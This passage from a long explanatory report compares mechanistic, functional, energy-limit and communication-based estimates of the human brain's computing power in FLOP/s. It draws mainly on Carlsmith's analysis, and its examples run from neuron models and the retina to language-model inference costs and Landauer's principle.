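Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, trained a smaller network of a different kind on the same data. The seven-layer network has no memory, so it has to process the last 153 milliseconds of input again at every step. The smaller model keeps a set of internal quantities that fade at different speeds, as the voltage and chemical concentrations in a real cell do. It updates them at each step and can then discard the old input. Spieler and colleagues found that about 20 of these quantities were enough.

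The seven-layer network has about 10 million adjustable parameters. The new model reached the same standard for predicting spikes with 53,000, and a version that first sums neighbouring synapses, as a dendritic branch does, needed 8,000. Both versions predicted the voltage much better than the seven-layer network.

These parameter counts can be roughly converted to FLOP/s. If each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the 8,000-parameter version needs about 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, that is 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is less than a thousandth of the figure from the seven-layer network but still 16 times the top of Carlsmith's range. Counting only the neurons of the cerebral cortex gives between 1.6 × 10^17 and 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

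| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold unit updated every 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's two equations | 13,000 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| Spieler and colleagues, 8,000 parameters | about 1.6 × 10^7 | about 1.6 × 10^18 |
| Spieler and colleagues, 53,000 parameters | about 10^8 | about 10^19 |
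| Beniaguev's seven-layer network | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |
| Hay's compartmental model | about 10^13 | about 10^24 |

Researchers are still looking for simplified neuron models that need less computation, mostly because they want to simulate large networks. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) replaces the dendrites of a detailed hippocampal neuron model with a small neural network attached to a one-compartment cell body. The hybrid closely matches the voltage of the full model and runs up to ten times faster. Adjusting only the cell body's parameters gave a worse match, so the dendrites do affect this cell's behaviour, but a small network can approximate their effect.

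Real neurons are also difficult to model because they do not respond identically to the same input. A fitted compartmental model produces the same output every time, so researchers run groups of slightly different models to reproduce the variation, which takes correspondingly more computation. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) takes a method that trains one network to stand in for all the models of a single neuron and extends it to a whole type of cell.

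### Counting molecules

Some of the highest estimates come from treating a component smaller than a neuron as a processor and counting how many of them the brain has, rather than from modeling how a neuron fires.

Kurzweil's 10^19 is the lowest of these estimates, and it assumes a peak firing rate of 200 signals per second. He allows 1,000 calculations per signal for the dendrites, which at one signal per second gives 10^17. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) also counted computation in dendrites and other parts of the cell, and based his estimate partly on the number of inputs and outputs in the cerebellum. His figure was 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, nearly two million times what he thought the fastest computer of 2013 could sustain in practice.

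Thagard estimated the brain's processing power at 10^21 operations per second by counting proteins as processors, assuming a billion of them in each of 100 billion neurons. The passage that Carlsmith quotes gives the total number of proteins as 10^17, but it is 10^20. Ten operations per protein per second would then give Thagard's estimate. Thagard conceded that a single protein might not count as a processor on its own.

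The physicist Jack Tuszynski (2006) based his estimate on the building blocks of microtubules, each of which is a pair of protein units. He counted four possible arrangements of the pair's loose ends, at least four states for an electron inside it, and at least two more from a chemical reaction that supplies it with energy, which gives at least 32 configurations per pair. Carlsmith lists the resulting estimate as 10^21 FLOP/s. But the number of states a molecule can be in doesn't show that the brain uses them to think, since a brick also has an enormous number of molecular states.

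Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, start from groups of neurons instead. They suggest that the brain's basic unit is a "neural sphere", a ball of connected neurons that can settle into many different repeating patterns of activity, each of which could store information. They simulated a sphere of five neurons from 221,551 starting conditions, most of which led to such patterns. From this architecture they predict 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s and 7.48 × 10^18 bytes of storage for the whole brain. They consider the estimate reasonable because it does not exceed the physical limit on energy efficiency, but many wrong estimates would also pass that test. The prediction depends on whether real circuits store information the way the five simulated neurons might.

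Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimates the computing power needed to emulate a brain, that is, to reproduce its internal workings at a chosen level of detail as well as its outputs. The estimates rise quickly with the level of detail. Modelling the brain as populations of neurons with smoothly varying activity would take 10^15 FLOP/s. Modelling a network of individual spiking neurons would take 10^18, although the inputs Sandberg and Bostrom seem to use elsewhere (10^15 components, 10 FLOP each, a thousand steps per second) multiply to 10^19. Including the cell's metabolism, the small molecules it makes and breaks down, raises the estimate to 10^25. Tracking the states of protein complexes would take 10^27, and following the random motion of single molecules would take 10^43.

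The last figure is 10^28 times the first, but both describe the same brain doing the same things. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to lie somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolism. They were not a random sample of neuroscientists, and the computing requirements at those two levels still differ by a factor of ten million.

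Carlsmith uses a computer chip to illustrate the danger of estimating from too low a level of detail. NVIDIA's V100 performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock cycles per second, so someone who did not know how it worked might count one operation per transistor per cycle and conclude that a replacement needs 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times too many. However, engineers designed the chip so that most of what its transistors do can be ignored, and the same may not be true of neurons.

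### Glia, neuromodulators and gap junctions

Estimates differ mainly because of the detail inside neurons, but other kinds of signal could add to the total. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, so if an average glial cell needed as much computing as an average neuron, the total would only double. Mu and colleagues (2019) found that in zebrafish, glia called astrocytes build up a record of failed actions and then make the animal change its behaviour. Still, a non-neuronal cell in the human brain uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which suggests that glia do less computing than neurons.

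Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that they would add little to estimates of the brain's computing because a signal sent to a large group takes few bits to specify.

Gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between cells, are harder to dismiss. A simulation might have to update them at every time step, because current can flow through them continuously. With one-millisecond steps, one gap junction would need as many updates as a thousand chemical synapses that each receive one spike per second. Gap junctions are much rarer than chemical synapses, but they would need fewer updates in total only if they were more than a thousand times rarer. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because experts treat them as minor.

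### Whether the detail matters

People who give low estimates and people who give high ones often agree on the biology but disagree about what to assume until there is more evidence. Stephen Larson, who works on OpenWorm, a project to simulate the nematode *C. elegans*, cautiously favors assuming the highest plausible amount of computation until we know how far a neuron can be simplified. Erik De Schutter points out that evolution works by adding complexity, and that many common simplifications are conventions without solid scientific support. Eric Jonas thinks active dendrites could require ten to 100,000 times as much computation as simply adding up the inputs.

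Even the detailed models may be too simple. A neuron can have several dozen of the 200 to 300 known types of ion channel, and Druckmann told Carlsmith that the tools for measuring them have improved very little in twenty years. The difficulty of simulating the worm C. elegans is often cited as a warning, but it is weak evidence that neurons do a lot of computation. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet according to Larson no model reproduces even half of its behaviour. Hodgkin-Huxley equations for all 302 neurons would take less than 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s, which any laptop can manage, so the obstacle is more likely to be missing data about the worm.

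In *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, Collins (2018) argues that a working model of an insect brain will need realistic dendrites as well as the correct wiring. He cites a compartmental model of a fruit fly neuron that predicted where on the cell certain currents arise. But several of his other examples use much simpler neurons. One of them, a model of part of an ant's brain built from Izhikevich neurons, learned a route through a virtual landscape.

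One argument that a neuron's computation is simple is that models needing little computing power can already predict its spikes well. A modified integrate-and-fire model from Brette and Gerstner (2005) correctly predicted 96% of a more detailed model's spikes to within two milliseconds. Song and colleagues (2007) predicted the firing of cells in a rat's hippocampus during a memory task with about 95% accuracy. Another integrate-and-fire model did worse, predicting 82% of the spikes of an inhibitory cell and only 60% of those of a pyramidal cell. Many of these studies also inject current straight into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites, so they cannot show that dendrites are unimportant.

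It is also unclear how accurate a prediction has to be, because researchers rarely know what a particular neuron does. A model could match most of a neuron's spikes and miss the few that matter. Carlsmith compares predicting a neuron's activity without knowing its function to predicting the volume and rhythm of a conversation without understanding any of the words.

Noise is the other main argument that a neuron's computation is simple. Ion channels open and close at random, which can shift a spike by milliseconds, yet people still think normally. Sandberg has argued that a brain whose functioning depended on its smallest details would behave erratically. When Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman added or removed a single spike in a large simulated network, the whole pattern of firing was different within half a second. A real brain that relied on such exact patterns would be constantly disrupted,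 which suggests that it relies on something coarser, such as average firing rates. There are exceptions, such as some neurons in an owl's hearing system that respond to timing differences of less than ten millionths of a second.

Some experts also infer from the small amount of information passing through a neuron that its computation is simple. With 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, a neuron might receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and send out far fewer. Carlsmith is not sure this inference works, because a small input can require a great deal of computing. For example, factoring one 800-bit number took the equivalent of about 900 years on a single processor core.

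Carlsmith leans toward the simpler view of neurons. He considers Hodgkin-Huxley equations for every neuron more than enough, and uses the 10^17 FLOP/s they would require as his upper estimate for firing decisions. He also says dendrites are probably the largest uncertainty in that part of the calculation. Spieler's smaller network gives him some support, because it cut the computation implied by the strongest evidence against him by a factor of a thousand. But if every neuron is as complicated as Hay's, the total is still above his upper estimate.

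Beniaguev and his co-authors suggested testing this more directly by training a living pyramidal neuron to do something that requires a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. The computer scientist Paul Christiano is very sceptical that a single neuron could. Zanichelli and colleagues propose starting with small animals instead, collecting complete data on the wiring, activity and molecules of individual worms, fish larvae and flies to find out which details a faithful emulation needs.

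## Scaling up from a part of the brain that machines can imitate

Researchers who use the functional method avoid the question of how much a neuron computes. They divide the cost of a program by the share of the brain that does the same job:

FLOP/s for the whole brain = FLOP/s for the program ÷ fraction of the brain that does the same job

If a program needs 10^10 FLOP/s to do the work of a thousandth of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^13 FLOP/s. It is easy to measure how much computation the program uses, but much harder to determine what fraction of the brain it imitates and whether it really does the same job as that tissue.

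### Moravec's retina calculation

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, chose the retina because neuroscientists understand it unusually well and because robot-vision programs perform similar operations. The retina is a paper-thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with about 100 million neurons. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through several kinds of intermediate cells to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell signals how the light in one small patch of the image varies across space or over time. Moravec therefore treated the retina's output as a million edge and motion detections per image, and calculated as follows:

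1. The retina handles about ten images per second with a million detections in each, which makes 10^7 detections per second.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second.
3. The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times the retina's, so matching the brain takes 10^14 instructions per second.

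Eric Drexler, an engineer who used the same method in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, treated an instruction as roughly equal to a FLOP. On that basis, Moravec's estimate is a tenth of a petaflop.

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second, divided among 100 billion neurons, gives only 1,000 per neuron. Izhikevich's simple neuron model needs 13 times as many. Moravec accepted that his estimate was probably too low for simulating real neurons. He had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce the combined output of groups of about a thousand neurons without simulating each neuron.

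Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, also used chess to check his estimate of 10^14 instructions per second for the brain. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a general computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second. That is a thirtieth of the estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak, because a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible and would have given 10^15. Some tasks suit brains so badly that the comparison fails altogether. Carlsmith points out that multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head takes a great many spikes, although a computer does it in one FLOP.

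### Scaling by size, neurons or synapses

The choice of scaling factor changes Moravec's estimate by up to a thousandfold. Carlsmith compared several factors, starting each time from 10^9 operations per second for the retina.

| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | Whole-brain estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Volume or mass | 4,000 to 100,000 times | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Number of neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10^12 to 10^13 |
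| Number of synapses | 100,000 to 1 million times | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Energy use | 4,000 times | 4 × 10^12 |

The range for volume is wide because people disagree about the size of the retina. Moravec's ratio implies a retina of about 0.015 cubic centimetres. Sarpeshkar multiplied an area of 2,500 square millimetres by a thickness of 0.16 millimetres and got 0.4 cubic centimetres, which lowers the ratio to less than 4,000.

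In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that he first scaled by neuron number in the 1980s and got 10^13. He later switched to volume because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the estimate rose to 10^14. Anders Sandberg objected that volumes are not comparable between tissues with such different structures, and preferred to count neurons. Anyone who thinks most of the brain's computing happens at synapses would naturally scale by synapse number. The lower, more plausible synapse counts give results close to Moravec's 10^14.

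Merkle made a similar calculation in 1989. He assumed that computing each ganglion cell's output takes 100 additions and that the retina does this 100 times per second, ten times Moravec's rate. A million ganglion cells then need 10^10 additions per second. The textbook he used listed 10^10 to 10^12 neurons for the brain, which is 100 to 10,000 times as many as in the retina, so he estimated that the brain performs 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. With the modern count of 86 billion neurons, the brain has 860 times as many as the retina, and his method gives about 9 × 10^12.

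### Newer models of the retina

Neuroscientists have since found that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. Some ganglion cells respond ahead of a moving object, which compensates for the delay in the eye's chemistry. Others signal when an expected flash does not appear. The retina also adjusts to light levels that vary by a factor of about a billion over a day.

Two groups have trained neural networks to predict the spikes of ganglion cells, a harder task than the one Moravec gave his programs. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) used recordings from salamanders. Their network's predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, close to the limit of about 0.8 set by the retina's own reliability. The network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for a single cell, but most of the computation is in early layers that many cells can share. Carlsmith calculates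 that if 2,500 cells share them, the network needs roughly 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 for a million cells. The network of Batty and colleagues (2017), which captured about 80% of the explainable variation in primate cells, needs about 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^14 for the whole retina.

These figures are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's. With the same scaling factors, they imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The top of that range is a thousand times Carlsmith's highest mechanistic estimate.

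There are good reasons to think the networks use far more computing than the job requires. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), the neuroscientist Markus Meister said that point neurons joined by simple synapses predict the retina's output well, and that a full model would need at most one point neuron per cell. At Izhikevich's 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, 100 million of them would take 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about an eighth of what the less demanding network uses. Carlsmith adds that an image classifier can classify the contents of a much larger picture ten times per second with about the same 10^10 FLOP/s that the salamander network uses for a 50-by-50-pixel patch. On the other hand, the researchers tested their networks on a narrow set of images and left out some of what the retina does, such as adapting to changes in light.

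Even an exact figure for the retina might not apply to the rest of the brain. The retina changes less with experience than other brain tissue, and signals run through it almost entirely in one direction, whereas neurons in the cortex have more connections and feed back on one another. Both differences suggest that the cortex does more computing per neuron. But Moravec argued that the retina probably evolved to do more computing for its size than average brain tissue, because sight matters so much for survival. Drexler agreed, since most brain tissue is less active than a working retina, and thought a reasonable correction would lower Moravec's estimate at least tenfold. Meister didn't think the retina was especially simple, since it probably has a hundred cell types, and he was sympathetic to scaling up from it to set an upper limit on the difficulty of simulating a brain.

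### Networks that hear, see and translate

Estimates can also start from parts of the brain other than the retina. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil used software by Lloyd Watts that imitates the parts of the auditory system that locate sounds. It needed about 10^11 calculations per second, and Kurzweil took it to cover a thousandth of the brain. He also used a University of Texas simulation of a piece of cerebellum with 10,000 neurons, which needed about 10^8 calculations per second. That is 10,000 calculations per second per neuron, about as much as Izhikevich's model needs, so applying it to every neuron in the brain gives an estimate close to a mechanistic one.

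Drexler compared the brain with three neural networks that had reached roughly human quality at narrow tasks. For each network, he took the computing power needed to run it at human speed and guessed what share of the brain's activity would do the equivalent job.

| Estimate | Task | Cost at human speed | Assumed share of the brain | Implied whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Locating sounds | 10^11 calculations/s | 1 in 1,000 | 10^14 |
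| Kurzweil | Simulating part of the cerebellum | 10^8 calculations/s | 1 in 10 million | 10^15 |
| Drexler | Recognising ten images per second | 10^10 FLOP/s | 1 in 1,000 | 10^13 |
| Drexler | Transcribing speech | 10^9 FLOP/s | 1 in 1,000 | 10^12 |
| Drexler | Translating one sentence per second | 10^11 FLOP/s | 1 in 100 | 10^13 |

From these comparisons, Drexler concluded that a one-petaflop machine, which cost about $150,000 in 2017, probably equals or exceeds the human brain in raw computing capacity. His argument does not depend on accurate estimates of the share of brain activity each task uses. A network that recognises images on 10^10 FLOP/s uses one hundred-thousandth of a petaflop, so if the brain had more capacity than that machine, it would have to do the equivalent job with less than one hundred-thousandth of its activity. The share would have to be below one millionth for transcribing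 speech and below one ten-thousandth for translation. Drexler considered it implausible that the brain would devote so little of its activity to all of these tasks.

The conclusion depends on how closely the network's task matches the brain tissue's, and Drexler admitted that the match is only approximate. His 1% for translation covers vocabulary, grammar and idiom but leaves out the broader understanding that a human translator brings to a text. If the network does only a small part of what the brain tissue does, it should be matched to a smaller share of the brain, which raises the estimate of the whole brain's processing power. Drexler also judged the shares in all three comparisons himself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be.

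### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

Image recognition is the best case for testing such a match, because researchers have compared the networks with recordings from the brain. Neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, respond to lines and edges, and units in the early layers of image classifiers respond to similar features. Cadena and colleagues (2019) used a network trained to classify photographs to predict the responses of neurons in this area in monkeys. The network explained about half of the variation in the responses that was due to the image.

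That is a smaller share of the neurons' activity than it sounds. The image accounted for a substantial part of the activity in only about half of the recorded neurons, and in those it accounted for about 28% on average. Multiplying a half by 28% and by a half gives 7%. The remaining activity may be noise or work that the classifier does not do. In mice, neurons that represent images also represent the animal's own movements, and their response to an identical scene depends on where the mouse thinks it is in a maze.

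Carlsmith tried to allow for these gaps. He started with EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and includes the right answer among its five best guesses about 95% of the time, roughly as well as a person. It takes 10^9 FLOPs per image. People can recognise ten images per second, and the network would need 10^10 FLOP/s to match that rate. He then varied his assumptions about how much of the visual cortex does the same kind of work and how much larger the network would have to be to match people fully.

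In his low case, a tenth of the visual cortex does this work and the network needs ten times as much computing, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain. In the middle case, a hundredth of the visual cortex does the work and the network needs a hundred times as much computing, which gives 10^15 to 10^16. In the high case, only a hundredth of the primary visual cortex does the work and the network needs a thousand times as much computing, which gives 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17. Each result is a range because nobody knows exactly how many neurons these areas contain.

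The tenfold increase accounts for the optic nerve having a million fibres, while the network takes about 150,000 input values. The hundredfold increase is the extra computing needed for a larger network that performs better on unfamiliar photographs. Carlsmith says he more or less made up the thousandfold figure. Choosing a different task would also change the result, since a network that finds and outlines several objects in a picture needs about 300 times as much computing as one that labels the whole picture.

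Carlsmith's main worry is that there may be no right answer to how much of vision a machine can imitate. He compares the question to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Naming objects is a small part of vision, which also includes judging distances, predicting movement and seeing how an object can be used. Still, only extreme assumptions push the total much above 10^17 FLOP/s, and he takes this as weak evidence that his mechanistic range is not far too low.

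### The cost of running a language model

Large language models cover much more of human ability than the networks Drexler used. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how much computation it takes to run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. Each weight used to process a token requires one multiplication and one addition. Attention, the step that relates the current token to earlier ones, adds more operations.

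A rack of 72 NVIDIA chips with a peak of 720 petaflops at 4 bits takes about one millisecond to do the arithmetic for reading 8,000 tokens. The rack can do 7.2 × 10^14 FLOPs in that time, or 9 × 10^10 per token. Writing a token takes up to about four times as much attention computation as reading one, so 10^11 FLOPs per token is a reasonable round estimate and 4 × 10^11 is a generous one.

People speak at about 150 words per minute, or about 3.3 tokens per second at roughly four tokens to every three words. The model therefore needs about 3.3 × 10^11 FLOP/s to generate text at the speed of human speech, about a three-thousandth of the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for the whole brain. The generous figure gives 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is still less than a seven-hundredth of Carlsmith's estimate.

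Other assumptions bring the estimate closer to 10^15 FLOP/s. Developers do not publish the sizes of the largest commercial models, but one that used a trillion weights for every token would need about 2 × 10^12 FLOPs per token, or nearly 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s at speaking speed. Many models also write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the trillion-weight model produced 100 tokens of reasoning for every token it spoke, it would need about 7 × 10^14 FLOP/s to keep up a conversation. These figures leave out training, which takes vastly more computing than a single conversation, and they include only arithmetic. Epoch AI found that when Kimi K2.6 writes its answer to an 8,000-token request, moving data to and from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, however many users share the rack.

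Scaling up to the whole brain requires an estimate of how much of the brain's work the model does. The model covers what people do in words: conversation, reading, writing, translation, and much of their general knowledge and reasoning. It leaves out sight, hearing, balance and movement, and its weights stay fixed while it runs, so it does not learn from a conversation as a person does. If the model does a tenth of the brain's work, the basic figure of 3.3 × 10^11 scales to 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and if it does a hundredth, to 3 × 10^13. The total exceeds 10^15 only if the share is below one three-thousandth, which is hard to believe of language and verbal reasoning together. For the trillion-weight model with its long reasoning, however, a share of one tenth gives 7 × 10^15.

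### Efficient and wasteful methods

The amount of computing a task needs also depends on the method, and the brain's method may be more wasteful than a computer's. Meister pointed out that synapses are noisy, so the brain uses many neurons to represent a single quantity that a chip can store reliably in one place. He expected AI with human abilities to use methods that suit silicon, and to need less computing than scaling up from the retina would suggest. He also thought people overrate the difficulty of what they do, since speaking, typing and playing the piano all produce only about 10 to 40 bits per second. Some tasks with short outputs, such as factoring large numbers, do need a lot of computing, but Meister saw no evidence that everyday human tasks are like that.

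Artificial networks waste computing too. The chip maker Cerebras has estimated that 50% to 98% of the multiplications neural networks do on ordinary hardware are by zero. Skipping them would lower the estimates by a factor of 2 to 50.

The choice of tasks biases estimates in the opposite direction. Researchers can apply the functional method only to tasks that programs already do, and programmers tend to solve the ones that need the least computing first. If the abilities that machines still lack need more computing per unit of brain, an estimate scaled up from chess, photographs or translation will be too low. Language models reduce this bias because one program handles so many kinds of task, but researchers who start from text still have to guess how much computing it takes to thread a needle or catch a ball.

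## Upper limits from energy and comparisons by communication

Researchers can always add detail to a neuron model, so the mechanistic and functional methods set no firm maximum for the brain's computing. Researchers using the limit method look for a maximum based on the brain's power supply. Erasing information takes energy, and the brain uses only about 20 watts.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

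The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum cost in 1961. Suppose a computer resets a memory cell to 0, whether it held a 0 or a 1 before. The cell had two possible states and now has one. Its entropy, a measure of how many states a system could be in, has therefore dropped by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.693. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell lost, and they gain it as heat. At an absolute temperature T, the minimum is:

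energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin (37 °C), which makes kT 4.28 × 10^-21 joules and the minimum energy to erase a bit 2.97 × 10^-21 joules. Twenty watts is therefore enough for at most 6.7 × 10^21 erasures per second, which Carlsmith rounds to 7 × 10^21. The same calculation in *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) gives 78 billion erasures per second for each neuron.

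The cap is generous because the brain uses some of its 20 watts for upkeep, such as making proteins. Rough estimates put that share at about 40%, so excluding it would lower the cap by less than half.

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, also started from 20 watts but got a cap of 1.6 × 10^22, because he put the minimum energy at 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. That is kT multiplied by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, instead of 0.693, the natural logarithm. He probably used the wrong logarithm, which made his cap 2.3 times too high.

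Sandberg's use of the wrong logarithm hardly matters for the cap, but it changes one of his comparisons. He divided the erasures among 100 billion neurons with 8,000 synapses each and got 20 million per synapse per second. That is about 17 times the 1.2 million FLOP/s needed to run the Hodgkin-Huxley equations at every synapse. With the natural logarithm, the ratio falls to seven. A computer running that simulation on 20 watts at body temperature could then erase only seven bits per FLOP, even if its hardware wasted no energy.

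### From erased bits to FLOP/s

An ordinary 8-bit addition turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least 8 bits unless the computer keeps a copy of an input. Real circuits also erase bits in the intermediate steps. The cap on FLOP/s therefore depends on how many erasures each operation takes.

| Assumption | Bits erased per operation | Most operations per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
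| One erasure per FLOP | 1 | 7 × 10^21 |
| 8-bit operation, counting only the lost input | 8 | 9 × 10^20 |
| 8-bit multiplication in an efficient digital circuit | about 500 | 10^19 |
| 8-bit multiplication, one erasure for each of 3,000 transistors | 3,000 | 2 × 10^18 |

All four rows assume that the brain's operations resemble a chip's. Landauer's principle limits only how many bits the brain can erase, and a computation need not erase any. If a computer multiplies 6 by 7 and keeps the 6 next to the answer, 42, it can recover the 7, so it has erased nothing. Splitting a number into its two prime factors also erases nothing, because multiplying the factors gives back the original number, yet it can take an enormous number of FLOPs. In theory, a computer can do any calculation in such reversible steps, using modestly more memory and time. If the brain worked this way, matching it could take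 more FLOP/s than the cap.

Several physicists whom Carlsmith consulted thought this unlikely. Jess Riedel pointed out that the brain must discard a great deal of information to turn trillions of photons into a decision about which way to dodge a rock. Jared Kaplan expected computing systems in general to erase about one bit per operation. Other experts were less sure. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thinks parts of the brain could come close to being reversible. Paul Christiano noted that if useful reversible mechanisms were available during evolution, brains may have relied on them from the start.

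### How much energy neurons actually use

Measurements of neurons give a better reason to believe in the cap, because neurons use far more energy than the minimum. A spike in the cortex uses 10^10 to 10^11 kT and transmits one or two bits. *Brain activity and cognition* reports a study of blowfly vision in which transmitting one bit took about 5 × 10^-14 joules, 17 million times the minimum. The article equates this with 10^4 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier. But at about 25 kT per molecule, that many would supply only about 10^-15 joules, still some 360,000 times the minimum.

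Sandberg compared the brain's energy use with the minimum energy needed to erase information. In one simple model, a network of neurons loses about one bit of information per spike. If 100 billion neurons each fire once per second, the brain loses 10^11 bits per second, which would require less than a billionth of a watt at the minimum energy per bit. The brain uses about 11 orders of magnitude more power than that.

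Christiano was very confident that the brain spends at least ten ATP molecules to do anything as useful as one FLOP. The brain consumes at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, so on his view 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s would be enough to match it. Carlsmith finds this kind of argument more persuasive than the one from erased bits. But it rests on a judgement about how much useful work a cell gets from ATP and, as he points out, barely uses Landauer's principle.

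*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* reaches the opposite conclusion about efficiency. It puts the brain's minimum power at 2.37 watts and its actual power for computing and communication at about 3 watts, an efficiency of 79%. The minimum comes from a model in which every new set of inputs replaces a stretch of electrical waveform, which counts as erasing all the information in the old stretch. At the Landauer minimum, 2.37 watts corresponds to erasing 8 × 10^20 bits per second. Even with 10^15 synaptic events per second, the top of Carlsmith's range, that is 800,000 bits per event, while most estimates of a synapse's storage are only a few bits. The 79% is therefore more likely to reflect the model's assumptions than the efficiency of neurons.

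Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separated the energy that cortical neurons spend on computing from the energy they spend signaling to one another. The preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computing and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. Levy and Calvert also found that the computing achieves 10^8 times fewer bits per joule than the best possible. If only the 0.1 watts counted towards the limit, the cortex could perform at most about 3 × 10^19 erasures per second. But there is no settled definition of where computing stops and communication starts in a neuron, and a different boundary would change the ratio of 35.

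Computers also use a lot of energy to move data. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a chip may use about 20 femtojoules (20 × 10^-15 joules) to add two 32-bit numbers and roughly 64,000 times as much to fetch them from memory.

### Comparing signal traffic

If brains and computers both use most of their energy moving signals, comparing their traffic may be more informative than comparing their arithmetic. Engineers measure a computer's traffic in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The test program builds a large random network of points joined by links, or edges. It then follows the links outward from each of 64 starting points until it has reached every point it can. The score is the number of links followed per second, which depends mostly on how fast the machine can fetch scattered data.

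A brain cannot run the test, so AI Impacts estimates its score by treating neurons as the points, synapses as the links and each synaptic event as one traversal. The brain's score is then its number of synaptic events per second, an estimated 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The fastest computer on the test in 2014, Sequoia, reached 0.24 × 10^14 TEPS, which is within that range.

To convert the brain's TEPS estimate into FLOP/s, AI Impacts (2015) compared the two measures in eight leading supercomputers and found a mean of about 1.7 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s, or roughly 590 FLOP per edge. Applied to the brain, this ratio gives 1.1 × 10^16 to 3.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts reports a slightly lower range, 0.9 × 10^16 to 3.37 × 10^17. That range fits the median ratio of 1.9 billion, which the calculation probably used.

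AI Impacts presents the traffic figure as a fairly independent check on estimates of computation, but the mechanistic method also starts from the number of synaptic events per second. The two methods differ in how many operations they assign to each event. Carlsmith uses 1 to 100 FLOP, based on what happens at a synapse, while the conversion from TEPS uses 590, based on the design of eight supercomputers.

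There is little reason to expect the same ratio in a brain, and AI Impacts says it has not investigated the question. Older processors did less arithmetic for each unit of communication than current AI chips do. The best balance between the two also depends on the task, and brains evolved under different constraints from those engineers face. Each point in the test's network has about 32 links, while AI Impacts estimates that the average neuron has 3,600 to 6,400. The count also leaves out signals inside neurons, which would matter if dendrites do much of the brain's computing.

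Christiano suggested comparing the brain with computers by how much data they move. He estimated that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. NVIDIA's V100 chip moves more, with 10^12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to other chips. If two machines are about equal in one respect and we know nothing else about them, the best guess is that they are about equal in others. The V100 performs 10^14 FLOP/s, so by this reasoning the brain does the equivalent of that or less.

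The same reasoning gives a much higher estimate when applied to memory. Storing one byte per synapse would take about 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked the traffic estimates and gave the communication method little weight.

### Ten bits per second

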